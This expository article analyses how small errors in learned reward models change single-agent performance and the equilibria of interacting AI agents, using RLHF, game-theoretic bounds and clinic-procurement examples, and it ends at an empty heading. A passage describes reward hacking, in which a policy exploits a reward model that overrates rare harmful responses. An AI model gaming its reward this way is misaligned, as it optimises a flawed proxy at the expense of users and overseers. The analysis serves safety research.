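# How Small Reward Model Errors Change the Outcomes of Interacting AI Systems

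## Learned rewards, games and equilibrium

A reward model is a learned function that estimates how good an outcome is for the person or group an AI system serves. Developers train systems on these estimates because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the better one. The estimate is always slightly wrong. If the error is small for every outcome, there is a theoretical limit on how much harm it can do when a system acts alone. But many systems interact with others. Agents working for different people bid against one another or share a road, and each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Predicting the outcome then takes game theory as well as statistics, and the harm from a small error is much harder to bound.

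### From comparisons to a score

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates it with an exchange from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the user preferred that answer. A reward model learns from many such choices, each consisting of a prompt x, the preferred response y₁ and the rejected response y₂.

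To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Developers fit the model by searching for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice, r is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers then train the assistant to maximize the score of its responses minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

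The formula also shows why some error always remains. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and any measure of the gap between learned and true reward has to ignore that constant. Small differences are also hard to detect. If two responses are 0.1 apart, people prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,500 comparisons of that pair to distinguish the preference from chance. No dataset has that many comparisons for every pair, so the reward model has to generalize from other pairs, which it does imperfectly.

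### What one agent can lose

Write r(a) for the true reward of an action and r̂(a) for the learned one, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε, whichever action one looks at. The largest gap is the uniform error. Let a* be the truly best action and â the action with the highest learned reward, which is the one the agent takes. Then:

r̂(a*) ≥ r(a*) − ε, because the error at a* is at most ε;

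r̂(â) ≥ r̂(a*), because the agent chose â;

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − ε, because the error at â is at most ε.

Put together, r(â) ≥ r(a*) − 2ε. The agent loses at most 2ε.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each score can be off by at most ε = 0.05. An action worth 0.70 may then score 0.65, while one worth 0.61 scores 0.66. The agent takes the worse action and loses 0.09 in true reward. An action worth less than 0.60 can never outscore the one worth 0.70, because its score stays below 0.65.

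Agents that act over many steps usually maximize a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An error of ε at every step shifts the total for any fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1−γ). The same three-line argument, with policies in place of actions, then bounds the loss by 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, which is small compared with the total, which can reach 100 if each reward is at most 1.

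Lobel and Parr (2024) prove both steps in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, as part of a more general result about agents that plan with an imperfect model of their world. The lemma also has a term for mistakes about what happens next, and their contribution was to tighten that part of the bound. When only the rewards are wrong, the earlier bound of ε/(1−γ) is already as tight as possible.

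### Small on average is not small everywhere

The proof needs the error to be small at â, which training doesn't guarantee. Training produces a low average error over the responses in the data, but the agent picks the response with the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 out of 10,000 responses perfectly and rates the remaining one, a terrible response, above all the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error is at most 0.0001, yet the agent picks the terrible response every time. Liu and colleagues discuss this problem, usually called reward hacking, and point out that optimization also changes which responses the system produces, so it may produce responses that were rare or absent when people made their comparisons.

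Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when this can happen. They measure harm by regret, scaled from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with average error below some threshold on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit. They show that any distribution covering every situation and action is safe if the threshold is low enough.

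The problem is that the error threshold can be extremely low. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a formula in which the threshold shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest situation-action pair in the data. If that pair appears once in a million samples and the tolerated regret is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range, even in the most favorable case. The formula is tight to within a factor of √2, so better mathematics will not raise the threshold much.

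Suppose instead that the threshold is fixed in advance at 1%. If some bad policy's behavior makes up less than 1% of the data, a reward model can overrate just that behavior, be right about everything else, and still pass. If there are more than a hundred bad policies, no two of which share any behavior, at least one must fall under 1% in any dataset, so no dataset is safe. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in countless styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will hardly occur in the data.

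The penalty used in RLHF doesn't restore the guarantee. The best policy under the penalty weights each response by its probability under the starting model times e^(r̂/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, so a large enough mistaken score outweighs a tiny starting probability. Less likely responses also appear in fewer of the comparisons that could have exposed the mistake. Fluri and colleagues prove that the failure is possible whenever each prompt has at least one bad response that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. This condition is probably easy to meet, since language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

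These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but not how often training would find one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect better. It analyzes policy gradient, the usual family of training methods in RLHF, in a simplified setting with a single prompt. In that setting, wrong scores on responses that the starting model almost never produces have a negligible effect on the trained policy, but for the proof to hold, those responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. Some errors help by underrating a mediocre response on which training would otherwise stall. I think the two papers are compatible, because Fluri and colleagues study a policy that has fully optimized the learned reward, while Shang and colleagues study one that has not yet done so.

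Measurements show that a reward model's average accuracy is a weak guide to how much it improves a language model in training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on 13 reward models each and compared each reward model's accuracy at ranking responses with the improvement it produced, as judged by a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. Even after they adjusted the accuracy scores to discount harmless errors, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper for reward models, likewise describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

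So even with one agent, the 2ε guarantee holds only if the error is small everywhere. Most of the theory for several agents still assumes such a uniform bound. Any failure that is possible under this assumption is also possible when the error is only required to be small on average.

### Two agents and a table

In game theory, a game is a set of agents, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. For example, two clinics, North and South, each have an AI agent that buys their supplies. Each agent can wait for a joint bulk order (Pool) or buy immediately by itself (Alone). If both pool, they get a discount. If both buy alone, they bid up each other's prices. If only one buys alone, its clinic gets the available stock cheaply, and the clinic that waited gets its supplies late.

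| | South: Pool | South: Alone |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Pool** | 10, 10 (9.8, 10.2) | 4, 9 (4.3, 9.1) |
| **North: Alone** | 9, 4 (9.2, 3.9) | 6, 6 (5.9, 6.3) |

North's payoff comes first in each pair. The numbers outside the parentheses are what each outcome is worth to the clinics and make up the true game. The numbers in parentheses come from the two agents' reward models and make up the learned game. The uniform error is now the largest gap between true and learned payoffs over all agents and combinations of actions, which is 0.3 here. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) calls such a learned game a uniform ε-approximation of the true one.

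A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the true game, both agents pooling is an equilibrium, since an agent that switched would get 9 instead of 10. Both buying alone is another, since an agent that switched would get 4 instead of 6. In a third equilibrium, the agents choose at random, each pooling with probability 2/3 and expecting a payoff of 8 from either choice. These three make up the equilibrium set, and equilibrium selection is the problem of which one the agents reach. This matters to the clinics because welfare, the sum of the true payoffs, is 20 when both pool and 12 when both buy alone.

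An equilibrium is strict if every agent would lose by deviating, and its margin is the smallest such loss. Pooling has a margin of 1 and buying alone has a margin of 2, so pooling is more fragile even though it is better for everyone. In the learned game, the margin of pooling falls to 0.6 because North's reward model scores pooling 0.2 too low and the alternative 0.2 too high. The random equilibrium is not strict, so it has no margin.

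In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone. If North pools while South buys alone, North could gain 2 by switching and South could gain 1, so this combination is a 2-equilibrium. The definition does not limit how much an agent's choice affects the others. When South moves from Pool to Alone while North pools, South loses 1 and North loses 6. Economists call the effect on North an externality, and nothing in the single-agent proof corresponds to it.

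The same definitions apply to Markov games, where agents act over many steps and their joint actions affect the next state as well as their rewards. Payoffs are then discounted sums of rewards, and strategies are policies.

### Where the error enters

In the table, each agent has a slightly wrong model of its own clinic's reward. This kind of error arises when developers fit a separate reward model for each agent, as Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) do for teams of cooperating agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. If all the agents use the same set of learned payoffs, they at least play the same game, even though its payoffs differ from the true ones.

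An agent can also know its own payoffs exactly and misjudge another agent's. Suppose both clinics' reward models are perfect, but North's agent assumes that South would get 10.1, rather than 9, from buying alone while North waits. Under that assumption, South does better buying alone whatever North does, so North's agent buys alone too. South's agent makes no mistake about the payoffs, so it expects the joint order and waits. North gets 9, and South gets 4 instead of 10. An error of 1.1 in North's estimate of South's payoff lowers South's actual payoff by 6, and the outcome is not an equilibrium of either the true game or the one North's agent assumed.

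*Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in general. Each agent knows its own cost, guesses the rest of the game, and plays its part in the equilibrium it computes. The gap is an agent's actual cost minus the cost it predicted. Even in a well-behaved class of games with a single equilibrium, the gap can be arbitrarily large when the agents' models differ only by an arbitrarily small amount. The effect of small errors about an agent's own reward is more firmly limited, at least when the agent acts alone.

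The middle line of the three-line proof compares two choices by one agent while everything else stays fixed. In a game, that comparison still works for each agent as long as the others' behavior is fixed, so an equilibrium of the learned game is always a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one. But the other agents have reward models too, and they respond to their own errors and to each other's changed behavior. They are part of each agent's environment, and a tiny error in their rewards may be enough to make them act quite differently. If each of several agents would lose at most 2ε by itself, how much can the people they serve lose when the agents interact?

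## What a small error still guarantees

Part of the single-agent guarantee still holds when agents interact. Any equilibrium of the learned game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one, however many agents there are. This limits how much each agent could gain by changing only its own strategy, but not how much harm the agents do to one another.

### The proof

Let s be an equilibrium of the learned game, and let s′ be the combination that results when agent i alone switches to another strategy. Write uᵢ for agent i's true payoff and ûᵢ for its learned one. Then:

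uᵢ(s′) ≤ ûᵢ(s′) + ε, because the error at s′ is at most ε;

ûᵢ(s′) ≤ ûᵢ(s), because s is an equilibrium of the learned game;

ûᵢ(s) ≤ uᵢ(s) + ε, because the error at s is at most ε.

So uᵢ(s′) ≤ uᵢ(s) + 2ε. This holds for every agent and every switch, which makes s a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. The result also holds when agents choose at random, because an expected payoff is an average over combinations of actions with the same weights in both games, so its error is also at most ε.

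The bound can be loose, as it is for the clinics' agents. The uniform error there was 0.3, so 2ε is 0.6. In the random equilibrium of the learned game, North pools with probability 0.69 and South with probability 0.73, instead of 2/3 each. If they play these strategies in the true game, North could gain only about 0.06 by always pooling, and South could gain less.

The middle line requires agent i to respond as well as possible, by its own reward model, to what the others actually do. Agent i doesn't need to know the others' goals. The bound therefore covers agents that train together, each on its own reward model, until none can raise its own learned score.

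### Finding the true equilibria from the learned game

With the two games swapped, the same three lines show that every equilibrium of the true game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the learned one. If s is only a 2ε-equilibrium of the learned game to begin with, the middle line becomes ûᵢ(s′) ≤ ûᵢ(s) + 2ε, and the total rises to 4ε. Together these give a containment in two steps:

equilibria of the true game ⊆ 2ε-equilibria of the learned game ⊆ 4ε-equilibria of the true game.

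Someone who knows only the learned payoffs of the clinics' game can thus list all the 0.6-equilibria under those payoffs, and the list will include every exact equilibrium of the true game. Everything else on the list is a 1.2-equilibrium of the true game. The 0.6 slack is necessary because a small error in the payoffs can remove an exact equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* proves both guarantees and credits the first to earlier work by Karl Tuyls and coauthors.

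These results come from empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for studying games that are too complicated to write down. Analysts program a set of strategies, simulate the combinations many times, and put the average payoffs in a table called the empirical game. This table corresponds to the learned game here. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to studies of automated bidding and pricing around 2001. One later study used it to explain why a 2003 tournament of trading agents was prone to ruinous price cutting.

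Simulation has the advantage that analysts can calculate how much data they need. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, give a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. If simulated payoffs lie in a range of width c, the game has K payoffs in total, and the analyst accepts a probability δ of failure, then

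m = c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations of each combination are enough for a uniform error of ε. For the clinics' game, with eight payoffs, a range of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, an error of 0.3 takes about 3,200 simulations of each combination. An error of 0.1 takes nine times as many. With ten clinics instead of two, there are 1,024 combinations, and an error of 0.3 takes more than 7 million simulations in all. Smarter methods need fewer. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, got much more accurate payoffs from the same simulations by also recording some of the order in which agents moved and what they observed.

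More simulations don't help with strategies that analysts left out. Wellman and colleagues point out that an empirical game usually covers only a small part of what agents could do, and that the simulator itself may be wrong. The containment covers only errors in the payoffs of strategies in the table. This limit also matters for reward models when training leads agents to behavior that nobody compared.

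### Correlated equilibria and Markov games

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each agent its part, as a traffic light does for drivers. No agent gains by disobeying. Cousins and colleagues extend the containment to this case by treating it as an ordinary equilibrium of a derived game, in which a strategy is a rule for what to do after each recommendation, such as obeying it. The payoffs in this game are averages of the original ones, so they are also off by at most ε, and obeying remains a 2ε-equilibrium.

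*Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021) proves the corresponding result for Markov games. The proof fixes the policies of all agents but one. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent problem, so the usual single-agent bound applies. If only the rewards are wrong, no agent can gain more than 2ε/(1−γ) in total discounted reward by changing only its own policy.

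Errors in predicting the next state can increase the bound much more than reward errors do. Subramanian and colleagues multiply total discounted rewards by 1−γ to put them on the same scale as a single reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.01 then contributes 0.02 to the bound. If the agents also plan with transition probabilities that are off by 0.001 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states), the bound increases by another 0.198.

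### A team trained on learned rewards

Mu and colleagues apply this kind of bound to their agent-specific reward models, training all the agents in a team on the sum of the learned rewards. Suppose there are n agents and each reward model is off by at most e at every step. The sum is then off by at most n·e per step, which adds up to n·e/(1−γ) over a whole run. The error enters once for the equilibrium and once for the deviation, so an equilibrium of the learned game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one with

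tolerance = 2n·e/(1−γ).

With three agents, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the tolerance is 6. If each reward is at most 1, the team's total can reach 300, so the tolerance is 2% of the largest possible total. With six agents, the tolerance and the largest possible total both double, so the percentage stays the same.

In their theorem, e shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so halving e takes four times as many comparisons. This rate is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem builds on a finite-data result that bounds the average *squared* error, and that bound shrinks no faster than 1/√N. The average error may therefore shrink only in proportion to the fourth root of 1/N, in which case halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The largest error could stay big even as the average shrinks. Mu and colleagues do prove that the largest error vanishes with unlimited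 data if the comparisons cover every relevant situation and action. To get closer to that coverage in practice, they keep collecting comparisons of the team's latest behavior during training. In three small simulated coordination tasks, teams trained this way did about as well as teams trained on the true reward, but the comparisons came from simple programmed rules rather than people.

The shared total also lets the single-agent proof apply to the whole team, provided training finds the joint policy with the highest learned total. In the example above, the true total is then within 6 of the best possible. But a team can get stuck in an equilibrium that improves only if several agents change their policies at once. The total there may be far from the best possible, even though the tolerance is just as small.

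### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The guarantee is much stronger for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's payoff is the negative of the other's. Such a game has a value v, the largest expected payoff player 1 can secure whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can also prevent player 1 from expecting more than v, so every equilibrium gives player 1 exactly v. *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) shows that a uniform error of ε changes the value by at most ε.

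Let v̂ be the value of the learned game, and take a strategy that guarantees v̂ there. In the true game, the same strategy guarantees at least v̂ − ε, so the true game's value v is at least v̂ − ε. The same argument with the games swapped gives v̂ ≥ v − ε. A player who uses the learned game's strategy in the true game therefore gets at least v̂ − ε, which is at least v − 2ε.

Procaccia and Rosenschein state this last result for the case where only one player uses the wrong game and the opponent plays optimally in the true one. But the player's strategy guarantees at least v − 2ε against any opponent, including one that uses a different wrong game. Disagreement between agents about the payoffs is therefore much less of a problem here than in other games.

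They assume that the learned game is also zero-sum, so an error in one player's reward must come with the opposite error in the other's. Two separately trained reward models will rarely satisfy this. Subramanian and colleagues show that this assumption isn't needed if the true game is zero-sum and both players follow the same equilibrium of the learned game. That equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. Each player therefore gets at least v − 2ε, because otherwise it could gain more than 2ε by switching to a strategy that secures v.

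This reasoning does not hold outside zero-sum games, because a player who makes a mistake about its own interests may also hurt its opponent. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-Payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. It finds that the leader's worst-case payoff is robust to small modeling errors if the game is zero-sum and fragile if it is not.

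### Three answers in a circle

Few interactions between people's agents are zero-sum, but developers can set up a zero-sum game to train a language model. Nash learning from human feedback does this to handle preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. That model gives each response a single score, so if most people prefer A to B and B to C, it predicts that most prefer A to C. But a group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose 53% of people divide evenly among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, listed from best to worst, and the other 47% divide evenly among the three reverse rankings. Each person's preferences are consistent, yet 51% of the group prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C, and 51% prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found such cycles in human preference data.

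In this method, developers first fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. They then look for the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other policy's. The two payoffs add to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. Because the game is symmetric, an optimal policy wins at least 50% of the time against any other policy.

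Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a win rate of 59.8% against the same model trained with RLHF on a summarization task. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and the same data. The preference model picked the better response in 94.8% of reasoning tests and the reward model in 87.8%, while their results on the other tests were close. A model that sees both responses side by side may judge them better for that reason alone, so cycles may not explain the difference.

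Now suppose the preference model makes a single mistake of 0.02 about the three answers, estimating that 51% prefer A to C when the true figure is 49%. Each row below gives one answer's win rates, with the mistaken estimates in parentheses.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 51% | 49% (51%) |
| **B** | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| **C** | 51% (49%) | 49% | 50% |

In the true game, the only equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. In the learned game, A beats both other answers, so the only equilibrium is always to answer A. The best reply to A in the true game is C, and A still wins 49% of the time against it. Although the policy is very different, its guaranteed win rate falls only from 50% to 49%, while the general bound of 2ε would allow a fall to 46%.

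The strategy moves so far in the 51% example because it has little effect on the win rate. If each answer in the circle beat the next 70% of the time, the same 0.02 error would change the mix only to about 34.5% A, 31% B and 34.5% C. But people may care about more than win rate. In the 51% example, each answer is the favorite of a third of the group, and after the error two thirds never see their favorite. The error also eliminates the mixed equilibrium, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as a record of unresolved disagreement.

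Developers usually add a Kullback-Leibler penalty here too. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the equilibrium unique and turns it into a quantal response equilibrium, which varies smoothly with the payoffs. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the 0.02 error shifts the mix only to about 36%, 33% and 31%. However, the penalty introduces a bias, because the penalized equilibrium generally differs from the equilibrium of the preferences themselves. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that one training method reaches an unpenalized equilibrium quickly if some equilibrium uses every answer. In the example, the true game meets this condition but the learned game doesn't.

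All of this assumes that the error is small for every pair of responses. Ye and colleagues prove that, with a cautious training method, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. But the shortfall is also multiplied by a factor that measures how poorly the data cover the relevant responses, and they expect this factor to be enormous for language models. In one RLHF run they cite, the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before training averaged more than e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

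### What the bound leaves open

In the clinics' true game, pooling and buying alone both meet the guarantee perfectly, although pooling is much better for welfare. We can't tell from the bound which one the agents will reach, or how an error affects that choice.

A small error also doesn't guarantee that the learned equilibrium resembles any true one. Procaccia and Rosenschein give a two-player example in which errors of at most 2 move the only equilibrium from payoffs of 10 each to −10 each. At the bad outcome, neither player could gain more than 1 by switching alone. Subramanian and colleagues mention a more hopeful result by Doraszelski and Escobar, which shows that for almost all Markov games, games with close enough payoffs have equilibria near the original ones. The result doesn't specify how close the payoffs must be.

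Errors in measuring welfare are not to blame for the loss in that example. Cousins and colleagues show that, for a fixed combination of strategies, average payoff changes by at most ε between the two games, as does the payoff of the worst-off person. The best achievable average changes by at most ε as well. Welfare can fall much further because the agents move to a different combination. (Some measures of welfare are fragile even when nobody moves. The geometric mean of payoffs of 0 and 1 is 0, but if the 0 becomes 0.01, it jumps to 0.1.)

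Finally, the proof assumes that all agents play the same equilibrium of the same learned game. Agents that compute equilibria separately may choose different ones. North could choose the equilibrium in which both clinics pool, while South chooses the one in which both buy alone. North's clinic then gets 4 but would have got 6 by switching, and welfare is 13. This can happen even if both agents know every payoff exactly, so outside zero-sum games no multiple of ε can bound the loss.

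## How equilibria vanish, appear and jump

In the clinics' game, errors of up to 0.3 shifted the random equilibrium slightly and left the other two unchanged. In more sensitive games, an arbitrarily small error can remove an equilibrium, create one, or make the agents switch to a completely different one. The effect depends on which payoffs are wrong as well as how wrong they are.

### Errors that make no difference

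An agent's best action depends only on how its own options compare when the other agents' actions stay fixed. Suppose North's reward model mistakenly adds 5 points to both outcomes in which South pools. Pooling then scores 15 instead of 10, and buying alone scores 14 instead of 9. The difference is still 1, so North's agent behaves as before.

The nonstrategic part of a game is the part of each agent's payoff that depends only on what the other agents do (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, 2010). Two games have the same payoff differences exactly when they differ only in this part (*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, 2025). Such games have the same equilibria.

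Most errors combine a shift shared by all of an agent's options with a change in how those options compare. When South buys alone, North's reward model scores pooling 0.3 too high and buying alone 0.1 too low. The average error, 0.1 too high, is shared by both options and has no effect. The remaining errors, 0.2 too high for pooling and 0.2 too low for buying alone, change the comparison by 0.4. The 2ε guarantee also concerns comparisons between one agent's options, so the largest error in any such comparison can replace 2ε. For the clinics, this lowers the tolerance from 0.6 to 0.4.

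Training a reward model on human comparisons leaves a constant in the reward undetermined. If people compare outcomes that differ only in one agent's action, this constant is nonstrategic, so it doesn't affect the equilibria.

The nonstrategic part does affect how good the equilibria are. If each clinic gets an extra 5 whenever the other clinic buys alone, the equilibria stay the same, but both buying alone now gives 11 each, while pooling still gives 10. Candogan and colleagues show that changing only the nonstrategic part can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no agent can do better without another doing worse.

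Nonstrategic errors can also matter if agents choose among equilibria by comparing payoffs. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, ties go to the equilibrium whose worst-off agent has the highest payoff. In a Markov game, an error that depends only on the state and the others' actions can matter too if the agent's own earlier actions influence the state.

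### Near the true game

Suppose developers keep improving the reward models, so that ε shrinks toward 0, and the agents play an equilibrium of each learned game in turn. If their strategies approach some combination s, then s is an equilibrium of the true game. By the 2ε guarantee, no agent at a learned equilibrium can gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching strategies. The largest possible gain varies continuously with the strategies, so it is 0 at s. Mathematicians call this property upper hemicontinuity. In a game with finitely many actions, it implies that every learned equilibrium is close to some true one once ε is small enough, though how small depends on the game.

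The reverse property, lower hemicontinuity, would mean that every true equilibrium has a learned one close to it once ε is small enough, but this often fails. Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, gives an example in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 2 wants to match player 1's number, and player 1 wants to choose x times player 2's number, capped at 1. If x is below 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. If x is exactly 1, any pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. If x is above 1, the only equilibria are both choosing 0 and both choosing 1. So if the true x is 1 and the estimate is 0.99, the equilibrium in which both choose 0.5 disappears, and there is no learned equilibrium near it.

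### An equilibrium that any error can remove

The same thing happens in a small payoff table from Procaccia and Rosenschein, where both players get 2 in one cell and 0 everywhere else. The table could describe two clinics deciding whether to join a shared records system that is useful only if both join. Both joining is an equilibrium, and so is both staying out, since a clinic that joins alone gains nothing.

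If North's reward model scores joining alone at 0.001 instead of 0, joining is better for North whatever South does. North therefore joins, and South's best response is to join too. Both staying out is no longer an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is close to it. This error can only help, because it rules out the worse outcome.

The opposite error can do harm. Suppose joining alone is worth 0.001 to North, perhaps because the system includes free backups, and the reward model rounds this to 0. The true game has one equilibrium, with welfare of 4, but the learned game adds a second with welfare of 0. The 2ε guarantee still holds at this second equilibrium, since North could gain only 0.001 by switching alone.

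Both staying out is an equilibrium only because each agent is certain the other won't join. If South joined even 1% of the time, North could gain 0.02 by joining. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, game theorists have proposed stricter definitions of equilibrium that rule out such cases by requiring each choice to remain optimal under small perturbations. Agents that keep experimenting would probably leave this equilibrium too, although the incentive is weak at first.

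### Small stakes, large shifts

Equilibria in which agents choose at random can move a long way without vanishing. Suppose a supplier's agent decides whether to prepare each shipment carefully, and a buyer's agent decides whether to inspect it. The supplier gains from being careless if the buyer trusts it and from being careful if the buyer inspects. The buyer prefers to inspect only careless shipments, but its stakes are just 0.1.

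| | Buyer: Trust | Buyer: Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier: Careful** | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| **Supplier: Careless** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |

The supplier's payoff is listed first. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses each action half the time. If the supplier is careful with probability p, the buyer expects 0.1p from trusting and 0.1(1 − p) from inspecting, which are equal at p = 0.5.

Suppose the buyer's reward model scores trusting 0.02 too high and inspecting 0.02 too low. The buyer's agent is now indifferent when

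0.1p + 0.02 = 0.1(1 − p) − 0.02,

which gives p = 0.3. The supplier is careful 30% of the time instead of 50%, although its own reward model is perfect. The buyer's agent, which has the faulty reward model, still inspects half the time, because that is what keeps the supplier indifferent. One way to picture the change is that the buyer at first trusts more often, the supplier responds by becoming careless, and this continues until inspecting looks as good to the buyer as trusting.

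Neither agent loses anything on average, since the supplier's expected payoff is still 0.5 and the buyer's true payoff is still 0.05. But if patients depend on these shipments, they now get careless ones 70% of the time, and neither agent's payoff includes the patients' interests.

In general, an error of ε in each entry shifts the supplier's mix by ε divided by the buyer's stakes. With stakes of 1, the same 0.02 error moves p only from 0.5 to 0.48. With stakes of 0.1, an error of 0.05 moves p to 0. If the error is any larger, trusting always scores higher than inspecting, so the mixed equilibrium vanishes and the buyer always trusts a supplier that is always careless.

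### Choosing between equilibria

An error can also change which equilibrium the agents choose while hardly affecting the equilibria themselves. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents each choose between two options. The options could be suppliers A and B, with the clinics getting a discount only if they choose the same one. Each gets 1 if both choose A, α if both choose B, and 0 otherwise.

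For every positive α, it is an equilibrium for both to choose A, for both to choose B, or for each to choose randomly, with probability α/(1 + α) of choosing A. None of these equilibria changes much when α goes from 0.99 to 1.01. But standard rules for selecting an equilibrium, such as taking the one with the highest payoffs, pick A when α is below 1 and B when it is above 1.

A selection rule is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that the strategies never change by more than L times the change in payoffs. Gonzales and colleagues measure the change in a strategy by adding up the changes in its probabilities, so a switch from A to B counts as 2. When α goes from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the payoff changes by 2ε. L must therefore be at least 2/(2ε) = 1/ε for every ε > 0, so no finite L is large enough.

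They attribute this to the existence of several equilibria rather than to the selection rule. That seems too strong for this example, because a rule of always choosing A would never jump. But no rule avoids jumps in every game. Suppose both suppliers are worth 1 if the clinics match, and a clinic that chooses B also gets a bonus t whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to choose A if t is below −1, and for both to choose B if t is above 1, so any rule has to switch somewhere in between. The random equilibrium doesn't connect the two smoothly, because its probability of choosing A rises with t.

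When α is close to 1, the jump causes almost no loss as long as both agents make it together. If the true α is 0.99 and both agents estimate 1.01, each clinic gets 0.99 instead of 1. The loss can be much larger under a rule that depends on more than the equilibrium payoffs. With two agents, for instance, risk dominance favors the equilibrium where the product of their losses from deviating is larger. Suppose that in the bulk-order game, buying alone while the other clinic waits is worth 8 instead of 9. Each agent then loses 2 by deviating, both when the clinics pool and when they buy alone, so a tiny error determines whether risk dominance selects pooling, with welfare of 20, or buying alone, with welfare of 12.

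Some training methods must choose among equilibria repeatedly. Nash-Q learning, a method for Markov games, treats its current estimates of long-run value in each state as a payoff table. It computes an equilibrium of that table and uses the resulting payoffs to update its estimates for earlier states. *Learning Rational Strategies* points out that small estimation errors may change which equilibrium Nash-Q chooses, so its analysis fixes a selection rule for every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if agents select different equilibria for their updates, the estimates may never converge.

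Gonzales and colleagues suspect that this problem affected their experiments with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Agents that computed a Nash equilibrium at every step learned more slowly and earned less reward than agents whose method always gave a unique equilibrium. They think inconsistent choices of equilibrium disrupted the division of labor, which the cooks had to maintain over many steps.

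### When agents disagree about which is better

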